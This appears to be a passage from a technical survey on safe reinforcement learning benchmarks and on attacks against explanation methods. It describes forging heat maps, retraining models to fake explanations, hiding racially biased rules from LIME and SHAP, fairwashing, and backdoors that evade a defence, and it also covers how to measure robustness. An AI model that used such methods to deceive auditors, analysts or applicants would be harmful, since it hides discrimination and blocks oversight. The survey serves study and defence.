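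In the main results, FOCOPS has the highest return on Push at level 1, with 64.3 against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip setting, so it didn't have this disadvantage. Its best return in the tuning experiments was 71.2. With better tuning of both methods, the order would probably have been reversed. The safety results are less sensitive to tuning. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and FOCOPS stayed near the limit on Goal and Push in almost every configuration, but PPO-Sauté either exceeded the limit or earned very little, depending on the value of one setting.

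A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same *tuning budget*, the number of trial runs used to find good settings. Researchers should report that number and rerun the chosen settings with new seeds, because the best result from many trials is usually partly luck. Three-seed trials are especially noisy. With identical settings, the PID method scored 31.4 on Push after 300 million steps in one experiment and 20.8 after 500 million in another. The longer training almost certainly didn't cause all of that drop.

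In safe exploration, tuning also causes accidents that none of the usual measures count. If a group tries 20 settings and reports the cost rate of the best, it leaves out the accidents from the other 19. Those accidents are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot the total would have to include them. An algorithm that works tolerably with its default settings might then be safer than one that works very well after 20 attempts.

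### Disturbing the agent on purpose

A cost of 20 per episode measures how much harm a policy did under test conditions, but not how close it came to doing more. One robot may keep well away from hazards while another follows their edges exactly. A small lidar error will barely affect the first robot, but it will make the second drive into hazards repeatedly.

Benchmarks can test this by interfering with the agent. Safe-control-gym lets users add disturbances to a robot's inputs and state, and change properties such as its mass. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on such interference. It offers more than 60 tasks, including some for safe reinforcement learning, and can disrupt the agent's observations, rewards and actions, as well as the environment. The disruption can be random noise or come from an adversary that tries to make the agent fail. Gu and colleagues found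 significant weaknesses in both standard algorithms and those designed to be robust.

For a safety benchmark, the natural measure is the increase in cost under disturbance,

$$\Delta_c = J_c(\pi,U)-J_c(\pi),$$

where $U$ is the disturbance. If noise in the lidar raises one policy's cost from 20 to 22 and another's from 20 to 60, the two are equally safe by Safety Gym's standards and very different in practice. The return needs reporting too, since a robot that freezes when its sensors misbehave will have a low cost. That may be the right reaction for a robot in a warehouse, but a drone that stops its motors in mid-air is another matter.

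The timing of a disturbance also matters. Adding noise to the test episodes shows whether a finished policy can cope, and adding it during training shows whether the agent can still learn. Corrupting the reward has an effect only during training, because a frozen policy no longer uses the reward. The source of the disturbance matters too, because small random errors tend to cancel out over an episode, while an adversary can push every reading toward the nearest hazard.

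### When the robot itself changes

Conditions can also change permanently. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover whose parts wear out as it crosses unfamiliar ground. The rover has to adapt while staying safe. It also shouldn't have to relearn everything when it returns to familiar ground, but neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task ruins performance on an old one.

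In the first benchmark, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah must stay below 3.21 metres per second. Its legs change every million steps, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. Because each condition returns, the benchmark can test whether the agent remembers how to handle it. The second benchmark is much the same but uses Ant. In the third, a robot arm performs a series of household jobs next to a coffee mug that it must not tip over, then repeats the series.

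Coursey and colleagues require that, at every stage, an agent's return on each earlier task stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best return it achieved on that task, and that its cost stay within the limit on the current task and all earlier ones. They found that existing methods generally fail to meet both requirements. One standard remedy for forgetting penalises changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks, but versions of it adapted to safety helped only partly.

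An average over the whole run can hide this failure. Each stage of the HalfCheetah benchmark lasts a million steps, or 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 200 in each of the first 50 episodes after a change and 10 in each of the other 950. Its average cost is 19.5, which is below a limit of 25, even though it spends 50 episodes after every change at eight times the limit. A benchmark with changing conditions should therefore report the cost just after each change and the number of episodes until the robot is safe again. It should also retest the robot on the earlier conditions.

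The agents in these benchmarks are told when a change has occurred. Coursey and colleagues chose this to study adaptation separately from detection, which is reasonable for an experiment. A real robot with a cracked leg may have to detect the damage from the way it stumbles, and it will probably have more accidents in the meantime.

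## Stating what an attacker on explanations can do and wants

A claim that an explanation method is robust means very little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. An attacker who may swap a picture for a completely different one can produce almost any heat map. If she may change each pixel only slightly, a defence might stop her, but the same defence could be useless against somebody who retrains the network. Anyone who disturbs a robot on purpose must similarly limit the size of the disturbance, because enough sensor noise will defeat any policy.

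Noppel and Wressnegger's threat model covers most published attacks on explanations. It describes an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker uses what she knows to get as close as possible to a goal, subject to constraints. The constraints deserve particular care in a benchmark, because an attack that reaches its goal counts only if it also meets them.

### What the attacker may change

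An attacker with *input* access changes an input $x$ to $\tilde x$ and leaves the model unchanged. To keep the change hidden, she has to keep $\tilde x$ close to $x$, so that $d(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon$. A common choice of $d$ is the largest change to any single value. With $\epsilon=8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, every pixel may become up to 8 levels lighter or darker. Noppel and Wressnegger also describe attackers who may alter only one region of an image, and attackers who need a single alteration that works on every input.

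With *model* access, the attacker changes the learned weights or builds a new model from scratch. The model will later run on inputs she has never seen, so the limits concern its behaviour as a whole. One option is to require that its accuracy on test data not fall by more than $\epsilon$. Another uses the *agreement rate*,

$$\mathrm{fid}_P(F,\tilde F)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[F(x)=\tilde F(x)\big],$$

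which is the probability that the original model $F$ and the manipulated model $\tilde F$ give the same answer, right or wrong, for an input drawn from $P$. Suppose both models classify 90% of the test pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different pictures. The accuracy hasn't changed, but the agreement rate is only 80%, and a customer who reran old cases would notice. An agreement rate of 99%, on the other hand, guarantees that the two accuracies on those pictures differ by at most one percentage point.

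The choice of $P$ matters too. Noppel and Wressnegger define global agreement over the complete space of possible inputs, but a tester can compare the models only on a sample, normally of realistic inputs. A manipulated model can agree with the original on all of these and behave quite differently elsewhere, and some attacks rely on this.

An attacker with *system* access controls everything between the input and the displayed explanation, including the explanation method. Noppel and Wressnegger apply the same limits on accuracy and agreement here, but point out that perfect agreement is easy to achieve because the attacker can keep the original model for the predictions and forge only the explanations. A benchmark for system attacks therefore needs another limit, such as one on how well the forged explanations fit the predictions.

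Some attacks combine several kinds of access. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker manipulates the model so that it behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. An attacker can also change a model indirectly by *poisoning* its training data. Noppel and Wressnegger considered it an open question how useful poisoning is against explanations. One known approach surrounds the targeted inputs with poisoned examples, but it takes a lot of work to forge a few explanations this way.

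What an attacker can change and what the attacker knows are separate parts of a threat model. For example, two attackers may both be limited to changing pixels, but one knows every weight in the network and the other sees only its outputs. If a benchmark doesn't specify what the attacker knows, a defence can look strong merely because the attacker knew very little.

### What the attacker wants

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attacks by what happens to the prediction and the explanation:

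| Goal | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | A picture gets a wrong label, but its heat map looks the same as before |
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | A lending model still decides by race, but race disappears from its explanations |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | A trigger causes a wrong label, and the heat map points away from the trigger |

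An attack doesn't belong in the table if it targets only the prediction and not the explanation, like the one that made a network label an image of a boxer and a tiger cat "airliner".

These goals call for conflicting defences. Keeping explanations stable under small changes to the input stops a prediction-preserving attack, but it helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants the explanation to stay the same. If a small change to the input switches the prediction from "dog" to "airliner", a useful explanation should change too. A benchmark should therefore score each goal separately, since an average could hide that a defence against one makes another easier.

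Attacks that change the explanation also differ in how precisely the attacker specifies the result. An *untargeted* attack only has to make the explanation different, for example by reducing the importance of the features that ranked highest. A *targeted* attack aims for one fixed explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered a picture so that its heat map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". In a *semi-targeted* attack, the target depends on the input. The attacker might invert every heat map, so that important regions look unimportant and vice versa.

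Targeted and semi-targeted attacks are the same for a single picture. Over a thousand pictures, the targeted attacker needs the same heat map every time, while the semi-targeted attacker needs a different one for each picture. Some targets may be impossible to reach, such as a map that gives every feature zero importance. Noppel and Wressnegger suggest using the genuine explanation of another realistic input as the target, because it is certain to look plausible.

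### Forging an explanation by changing the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the explanations of 512 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose pictures that the network classified correctly and limited how much each pixel could change. The attack altered each picture in up to 300 small steps and, of the versions that the network still gave the original label, kept the one with the most distorted explanation. They tried to lower the importance of the top-ranked pixels in one variant and to move the centre of the heat map as far as possible in another. Both variants distorted the explanations far more than random noise of the same size did.

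But random noise alone also changed the explanations a lot. With a limit of 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after noise was added. Some of the change measured under attack may therefore come from ordinary instability, so a benchmark needs to report the result for random noise of the same size next to the result for the attack.

In a picture of a truck, Ghorbani and colleagues also moved the heat map's focus to a cloud above the truck. They call this attack targeted, although it specifies only a region and many different heat maps would satisfy it. Dombrowski and colleagues tried the harder task of reproducing a complete heat map. For each of six explanation methods, they chose 100 pictures at random and tried to give each one the heat map of another picture. The forged maps closely resembled their targets. The network's label never changed,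 and the median change in its outputs was only about 0.001.

This is possible because many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the gradient can jump where two pieces meet even if the output doesn't. For example, a tiny network can compute $f(a,b)=\max(a,b)$. At $a=1.00$ and $b=0.99$, the output is 1.00 and a small change in $b$ has no effect, so a gradient-based explanation attributes the output entirely to $a$. If each input moves by 0.01, to $a=0.99$ and $b=1.00$, the output is still 1.00, but the explanation now attributes it entirely to $b$.

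Both explanations in this example correctly describe what the function does at that point. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same of their attacks, and attribute the fragility to the network rather than the explanation method. A large change in the explanation therefore doesn't prove that the explanation method made an error, but it may still mislead a person who assumes that two nearly identical pictures have the same explanation.

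*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, overstates these results. It lists GradCAM among the methods that the two papers attacked, but neither paper tested it. It also claims that the explanation can change by an arbitrarily large amount. That can't be true of gradients in a fixed network of this kind, which has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many gradients.

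Both of the older attacks use the network's gradients, so the attacker needs the network itself or a good copy. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) needs only the predictions and explanations that a system returns, and it changes the image in a single step. *eXIAA* reports very different explanations with unchanged prediction probabilities for two ImageNet networks, one of them a transformer. An online service that displays an explanation with every answer gives an attacker all the information this method requires, so keeping the weights secret offers less protection than it did before.

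### Forging explanations by changing the model

An input attack has to start again for every picture. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network instead, so that its explanations would be wrong for pictures the attacker had never seen. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with the objective

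$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_C+\lambda\,\mathcal L_F ,$$

where $\mathcal L_C$ penalises wrong predictions, $\mathcal L_F$ penalises explanations that differ from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

In one version, the attacker wanted every heat map to highlight the frame of the picture. By Heo and colleagues' own threshold, this attack fooled GradCAM on 89%, 97% and 82% of 10,000 validation pictures for the three networks. In another version, they tried to swap the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. For GradCAM on ResNet50, this worked in 76% of cases for one class and 88% for the other. It almost never worked on DenseNet121, another of the three networks.

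Heo and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at around two percentage points, but their results include a larger loss for ResNet50, from 76.1% to 73.0%. More importantly, the agreement rate can't be worked out from these accuracies. Two models with accuracies of 76.1% and 73.0% could agree on anywhere from 49.1% to 96.9% of the pictures, so somebody who had kept the original model might detect the manipulation easily or not at all.

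The hiding limit can also determine whether an attack succeeds. When Heo and colleagues attacked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of a picture, they had to lower the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct label is among its five best guesses) by about 10 percentage points to forge a convincing explanation. This attack would succeed on a benchmark with no limit on accuracy loss but fail on one with a two-point limit.

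Retraining could have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new heat maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this for one manipulated network by disturbing the pixels of 10,000 pictures in the order of importance given by the heat maps. Using the order from the original heat maps had almost the same effect on the manipulated network as on the original one. The pixels ranked highest by the forged heat maps mattered less than random ones. So this network still relied on much the same parts of the picture, and its new explanations were false.

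A theoretical result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps explain why a model's explanations can change while its predictions stay the same. Realistic data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a model's behaviour outside that part doesn't affect its accuracy. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ are equal in all realistic data. The models $f=a$, $f=b$ and $f=101a-100b$ then make identical predictions on that data. A gradient-based explanation would credit only $a$ in the first model, only $b$ in the second, and would report large, opposite influences for the two features in the third.

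### Hiding a biased decision rule

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used the same freedom to conceal discrimination. LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining models whose inner workings are unknown. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, gets the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear formula to those predictions. The formula's weights are the explanation. SHAP works similarly, but replaces some of the person's features with typical values from other people and weights the results according to a rule from game theory.

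Many of these altered copies look nothing like real people, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues trained such a detector and built the classifier

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the biased rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real applicants get the biased decision. The explanation method mostly sees the harmless rule, because most of its queries are artificial.

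In an experiment with the records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, the biased rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. For one defendant, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature zero. After the attack, race had a weight of zero, and an invented feature with no connection to race had a weight of 0.42. The table shows how often the attack with one harmless feature removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the new classifier agreed with the biased rule:

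| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | Agreement, LIME attack | SHAP fooled | Agreement, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | Racial composition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool without changing some of the biased decisions. In the communities data, the attack hid the sensitive feature every time, but a quarter of the decisions no longer followed the biased rule. By construction, this can happen only when the detector mistakes a real community for an artificial copy. An attack aimed at LIME also had no effect on SHAP, so a regulator gains an advantage by not announcing the explanation method in advance.

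The agreement rate means something different here than it does for a customer whose model someone has tampered with. The regulator never sees the original biased rule, so a low agreement rate doesn't expose the attacker, but it means she gets less of the discrimination she wanted. In this case, a benchmark should probably report the rate as a measure of what the attacker gives up, not as a condition for staying hidden.

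A simpler objection to the experiment is that a regulator who knew the defendants' race wouldn't need an explanation to find a bias this extreme. Comparing the decisions for each group would show that the classifier labels every African-American defendant high-risk. Explanations matter more when the bias is subtle or the regulator can't see decisions for whole groups, so a benchmark should include such cases.

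Noppel and Wressnegger count this as a system attack, although the regulator runs LIME or SHAP without interference and the attacker controls only the classifier. In *fairwashing*, by contrast, the company itself supplies the explanation. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model's decisions but look fair. The company can then present one of these lists as its reasoning.

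In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such a list can also justify later decisions about people outside the group it was made for. Lists made for one model also worked for other models. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that detection will be difficult in practice. These results suggest that a fairwashed explanation may pass when an auditor checks it against new cases, which is a natural test to use.

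### Deceiving an analyst

Explanations can help a security analyst decide whether a suspicious file is dangerous. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) examined this use for systems that detect malicious Android apps and PDF files and find vulnerabilities in source code. They point out that an analyst can't investigate many features at once. An attacker therefore doesn't have to forge a complete explanation. Pushing one incriminating permission out of the top few features may be enough to make the analyst miss an attack or waste time on the wrong lead.

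Input access is a realistic assumption for malware, because the attacker writes the app. The usual limit on the size of the change is much less realistic, because an analyst has no harmless original to compare the app with, so a large change is no more conspicuous than a small one. The app still has to run and do its damage, and a malware benchmark should test directly whether it does. Warnecke and colleagues also mention inputs that slow down the computation of an explanation, which the goals in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme don't cover.

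An attacker could plausibly have access to the model when a company downloads it or pays somebody else to train it. The victim may be another program. Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of Februus, a defence that uses GradCAM to locate a backdoor's trigger. A backdoor that also manipulates GradCAM can evade Februus.

Medical images are a less convincing case for a deliberate attack. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker would have to alter the image before it reached the network, and would have to want a correct diagnosis with a misleading explanation. The consequences for the patient could be serious, but the results with random noise suggest that a misleading heat map is more likely to be accidental.

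### Deceiving an auditor or an applicant

An auditor who checks a model for bias faces an attacker with much more control. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and hides this from the regulator instead of fixing it. Model access is realistic because the developer owns the model. System access is also realistic if the auditor sends queries to the company's server. Input attacks make little sense if the auditor chooses the inputs, but a company that supplies the test data can select cases that make the model look fair. Baniecki and Biecek include such biased sampling in their list of attacks. A deceived auditor may approve a discriminatory model that then makes thousands of decisions.

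Rejected loan applicants are in an even weaker position. They see one explanation of one decision and usually can't query the model. The lender has full control of the system and hardly needs to hide anything. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her income were twice as high. Explanation methods often disagree, so the bank can choose the explanation it prefers. The applicant loses the chance to contest the decision and may spend years trying to raise her income for nothing.

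*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. It also argues that legal rights to an explanation offer only weak protection, because they typically don't require the explanation to be faithful. On this view, defending explanations against attack would do little for applicants, since even an honest explanation gives them poor grounds for an appeal. That seems too pessimistic if the explanation at least names the right feature, because an applicant who learned that her gender had counted against her could take that to a lawyer.

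### Evidence from people

The main experiments test only indirectly whether these attacks deceive people. Dombrowski and colleagues inspected their altered pictures themselves and published them all so that readers could judge. Pesce and Wei used a formula that estimates how similar two pictures look. Heo and colleagues counted heat maps that passed a threshold, and Slack and colleagues counted how often a feature ranked near the top. None of them tested whether an analyst would clear a malicious file, an auditor would approve a biased model or an applicant would give up an appeal.

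The missing evidence could change the ranking of attacks. A heat map that highlights the frame of every picture succeeds completely by Heo and colleagues' measure, but an auditor who saw ten of them in a row would probably suspect a fault. A forged map that shifts the highlight from the animal to a nearby bush might score lower but deceive more people. In the bank case, the applicant has nothing to compare the explanation with, so the similarity scores researchers use for pictures are almost no help in predicting whether she would believe it.

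## Measuring whether an explanation withstood an attack

A tester judging an attack on explanations has to decide how much an explanation may change before it counts as manipulated. Some change is legitimate, because a different input can require a different explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger collected the definitions of robustness that researchers use and worked out which imply which others.

### What robust should mean

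The definitions compare the explanation $h(x)$ of an input with the explanation $h(\tilde x)$ of an altered input. One common requirement is that nearby inputs have *similar* explanations:

$$d_E\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever}\quad d_X(x,\tilde x)\le\delta .$$

Here $d_X$ measures the distance between inputs and $d_E$ the distance between explanations. Another requirement, *Lipschitz continuity*, is that the explanation change no faster than a fixed multiple $K$ of the change in the input:

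$$d_E\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\le K\,d_X(x,\tilde x).$$

With $K=5$, an input change of 0.01 allows the explanation to change by 0.05. Within a radius $\delta$, an explanation that meets the Lipschitz requirement also meets the similarity requirement for any $\varepsilon\ge K\delta$. (Noppel and Wressnegger's lemma prints this inequality the wrong way round, but their proof has it right.)

The reverse doesn't hold, because an explanation can jump, as the gradient of $\max(a,b)$ does where $a=b$. Inputs on either side of that line can differ by 0.01 in each value while their explanations differ by 1, so $K$ would have to be at least 100. For inputs that differ by 0.001, $K$ would have to be at least 1,000, and no fixed $K$ is large enough for every pair. Gradient explanations of piecewise linear networks break the Lipschitz requirement at every such jump, however small.

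Both requirements have a version that applies only if the prediction stays the same, $F(x)=F(\tilde x)$, so the explanation may change when the prediction does.

A definition can apply around one particular input or to every pair of inputs. Benchmarks can test only the first kind, and only on the inputs they contain. Generalising from those inputs is hard, and Noppel and Wressnegger sketch a case in which no useful radius works around every input. A definition that covers every pair can also be too strict. If any two inputs within a distance $\delta$ must have exactly the same explanation, then all pictures need the same explanation, because one can usually get from any picture to any other in steps smaller than $\delta$.

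Authors do not agree on names for these definitions. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses "attributional robustness" for the Lipschitz requirement. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2021) uses it to mean that nearby inputs with the same prediction have similar explanations. A gradient explanation with many tiny jumps could be robust by the 2021 definition but not by the 2020 one.

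Warnecke and colleagues instead call an explanation method robust if no adversarial change to the input can decouple the explanation from the prediction. The gradient of $\max(a,b)$ meets this definition because it correctly describes the function on both sides of the jump, but it fails the Lipschitz requirement. Their definition is probably closer to what an analyst cares about, but it is much harder to test because the tester has to know what the prediction relied on.

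### Rules that stop one attacker and help another

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog. The same-prediction version of the similarity rule is enough to stop her from changing the heat map while keeping the prediction. But the rule doesn't apply once the prediction changes to "cat", so it doesn't stop her from changing both the prediction and the heat map.

The defender could drop the condition and require similar heat maps whatever the prediction. This stops an attacker who wants to change both the prediction and the heat map, but it helps one who wants to change the prediction and keep the heat map. The defender could then also require the heat map to change by some minimum amount whenever the prediction changes, but that would help an attacker who wants a wrong prediction and a heat map as different as possible from the original.

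Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far these conflicts go, but the conflicts arise only where an attacker can change the prediction. If the model still classifies the dog picture as "dog" after every permitted alteration, the same-prediction rule covers every case. Even a benchmark that is only about explanations should therefore report robust accuracy alongside its measurements of them.

### Five measurements

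Each of these definitions is either met or not met, and one bad input is enough to violate it. A benchmark also needs to measure partial success. Noppel and Wressnegger suggest counting the pairs of inputs that meet the requirement, or measuring how far pairs are from meeting it, on average or in the worst case.

Hahnemann and colleagues average over the test inputs. In the table, $h_0$ gives the explanations of the original model and $h$ gives those of the model under test, usually a defended version of the original. The attacked input is $\tilde x$, the attacker's target explanation is $t$, and $\tau$ is a threshold.

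| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeability | $\mathbb E[d_E(h(\tilde x),t)]$ | Attacked explanation and target |
| Fooling rate | $\Pr[d_E(h(\tilde x),t)<\tau]$ | The same distance, against a threshold |
| Vulnerability | $\mathbb E[d_E(h(\tilde x),h(x))]$ | Explanations before and after the attack |
| Explanation shift | $\mathbb E[d_E(h_0(x),h(x))]$ | Clean explanations of both models |
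| Deviation | $\mathbb E[d_E(h_0(x),h(\tilde x))]$ | Original clean and defended attacked explanation |

A *low* forgeability is bad for the defender because it means that the attacker got close to her target. Hahnemann and colleagues call the explanation shift "fidelity", although a higher value means that the defence changed the explanations more. Noppel and Wressnegger use "fidelity" for the agreement rate between two models, where higher is better. The papers share two authors, so a reader can easily confuse the two meanings.

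Forgeability and fooling rate need a target, so they can't be computed for an attacker who only wants the explanation to change. Vulnerability can always be computed, but its meaning depends on the attacker's goal. When Hahnemann and colleagues ran an explanation-preserving attack on undefended models, vulnerability and robust accuracy were both 0.000. The attack had succeeded completely, because every prediction was wrong and the explanations had hardly changed. Yet these models would get a perfect score in a table that always treats low vulnerability as good.

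Robust accuracy can also mislead. Under an attack meant to preserve predictions, the accuracy of the undefended models rose from 91.9% to 100%. The attack pushes every picture towards its correct label, so for the 8% of pictures that the models had got wrong, it corrected the prediction instead of preserving it. As with manipulated models, a benchmark should therefore check agreement with the earlier prediction as well as accuracy.

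### A four-pixel example

Suppose a picture has four pixels and the distance between explanations is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences. The original model attributes its prediction entirely to the first pixel. An attacker wants the explanation to attribute the prediction to the last pixel instead.

| Explanation | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original model, clean picture | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
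| Defended model, clean picture | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| Defended model, attacked picture | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) |
| Attacker's target | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The measurements are then:

- **Explanation shift:** $(0.2^2+0.2^2)/4=0.02$
- **Vulnerability:** $(0.2^2+0.2^2)/4=0.02$
- **Deviation:** $(0.4^2+0.2^2+0.2^2)/4=0.06$
- **Forgeability:** $(0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2+1^2)/4=0.36$

The defence changed the clean explanation slightly, the attack changed it slightly more, and the result is still far from the target. With any threshold below 0.36, the attack on this picture counts as a failure.

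The deviation is larger than the shift and the vulnerability combined. This can't happen with an ordinary distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Noppel lists the triangle inequality among the assumptions of his theory of robustness, but mean squared error doesn't satisfy it. One of the theory's results is that if every explanation near an input is within $\varepsilon$ of that input's explanation, then any two of them are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. For mean squared error, the bound is $4\varepsilon$. Taking the square root of each mean squared error restores the triangle inequality, and the shift and the vulnerability become 0.141 each and the deviation 0.245.

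### Explanations that never change

Replacing the defended model with one whose explanation is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every input gives a vulnerability of exactly 0, because no attack can change this explanation. The constant explanation also meets even the strictest requirement that explanations be similar. However, it contains no information about any picture, much as the robot that stays safe by standing still does not complete its task.

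The problem shows in the explanation shift, the distance from the original explanation, which is $(0.75^2+3\times0.25^2)/4=0.1875$, more than nine times that of the defended model. Hahnemann and colleagues introduced the comparison with the original model for this reason, and they criticise earlier work on defences for largely overlooking it.

Robust Attributional Regularization, a 2019 training method that defends against attacks on explanations, penalises differences between a model's explanations of a clean input and its attacked version. In the general form given by Hahnemann and colleagues, a model can reduce this penalty to zero by explaining every input identically. Their own methods remove this shortcut by also penalising differences from the original model's explanations.

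Forgeability is misleading in a different way here. The constant explanation is 0.1875 from the attacker's target, while the attacked explanation of the defended model was 0.36 away, so the constant model looks easier to forge even though no attack has any effect on it. Measuring the distance to the target before the attack as well corrects this. For the defended model, that distance was 0.42, so the attack brought the explanation 0.06 closer. For the constant model, it was 0.1875 before and after. Hahnemann and colleagues don't report this starting distance, but it takes almost no computation and would make it easier to compare models whose clean explanations differ.

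### When a forged explanation counts as a success

A forgeability of 0.10 means little to most people, and it could be an average of very different results. If an attack leaves half of the explanations 0.02 from the target and the other half 0.18 away, the average is 0.10, the same as if every explanation were 0.10 away. The fooling rate can distinguish these cases, but calculating it requires a threshold.

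Hahnemann and colleagues set theirs with the help of seven annotators, for GradCAM explanations of small photographs:

1. They collected explanations of randomly chosen test pictures from two models. One model had no defence. The other had a defence called ATEX, which they picked because its forgeability varied a lot.
2. Each annotator labelled every explanation as close to the target or too distant from it. The majority decided.
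3. For every threshold from 0.02 to 0.20, in steps of 0.001, they computed the share of "close" explanations that fell under the threshold (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of "distant" ones that did not (the true negative rate, TNR).
4. They chose the threshold with the highest value of $\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}}$.

Steps 3 and 4 are a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) analysis. Suppose one threshold has rates of 0.90 and 0.80, and a looser one has 0.99 and 0.70. Their scores are 0.85 and 0.83, so the stricter threshold is better. A threshold that counts every explanation as close has rates of 1 and 0, so its score is zero.

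The attacks had three possible target maps, which highlighted a square, the right half of the picture or the left half. The thresholds were 0.084, 0.141 and 0.132 respectively. An explanation at a distance of 0.10 from the target therefore counts as forged if the target is the right half, but not if it is the square. A fooling rate is meaningful only for the target, the distance measure and the kind of explanation that the annotators saw, so a benchmark with new targets needs new annotations.

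The annotators didn't agree equally well on all three. Hahnemann and colleagues measured agreement with *Fleiss's kappa*,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often two annotators agree on average and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If the annotators label half of the explanations "close", chance agreement is 50%, and the reported values mean roughly this:

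| Target | Kappa | Two annotators agree on | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.73 | 87% of explanations | 0.084 |
| Right half | 0.70 | 85% | 0.141 |
| Left half | 0.45 | 72% | 0.132 |

Hahnemann and colleagues describe all three values as high agreement, which is generous for the left half. Two people who disagree on more than a quarter of the cases don't share a clear idea of what "close" means. Majority voting helps if the disagreements are random slips, because about one label in six would then be wrong, but a majority of seven would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But the disagreements probably concentrate on borderline explanations, which are the ones that determine the threshold. A benchmark can reduce this problem by reporting the fooling rate at several thresholds. If a small change in the threshold reverses the order of two defences, the benchmark hasn't shown that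 either is better.

The annotators also judged whether a map resembled the target, not whether it would deceive anyone. Hahnemann et al. thank four colleagues for helping to determine the thresholds, so some annotators were probably researchers who knew what such attacks look like.

### Distance measures that disagree

Mean squared error is only one way to compare explanations. Three others are common:

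- **Top-$k$ overlap** is the share of the $k$ most important features that two explanations have in common, $|T_1\cap T_2|/k$. Warnecke and colleagues mostly use $k=10$, because an analyst typically looks at about ten features.
- **Pearson correlation** is 1 if one explanation is a rescaled copy of the other, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.
- **Structural similarity** (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small regions of two images. Its maximum is 1, for identical images.

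Suppose the original explanation of a four-pixel picture is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0). One attack doubles all the values and another swaps the first two.

| Attacked explanation | Squared error | Correlation | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.105 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Swapped: (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0 |

The squared error of the doubled explanation is 21 times that of the swapped one. Correlation and overlap show a change only in the swapped explanation. Only the swap matters to a malware analyst who starts with the most important feature.

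Rescaling can resolve part of this. Noppel and Wressnegger allow a tester to multiply one explanation by any positive number before comparing it with another, because only relative importance should count. Noppel adds that people usually scale explanations from 0 to 1, and that display software often does so automatically. After such scaling, the doubled explanation is identical to the original, and the swapped one has a squared error of 0.02. A benchmark's result can thus depend on how display software scales explanations, so the benchmark's specification should state the scaling. It also has to cover constant explanations, which have no range to scale and for which correlation is undefined.

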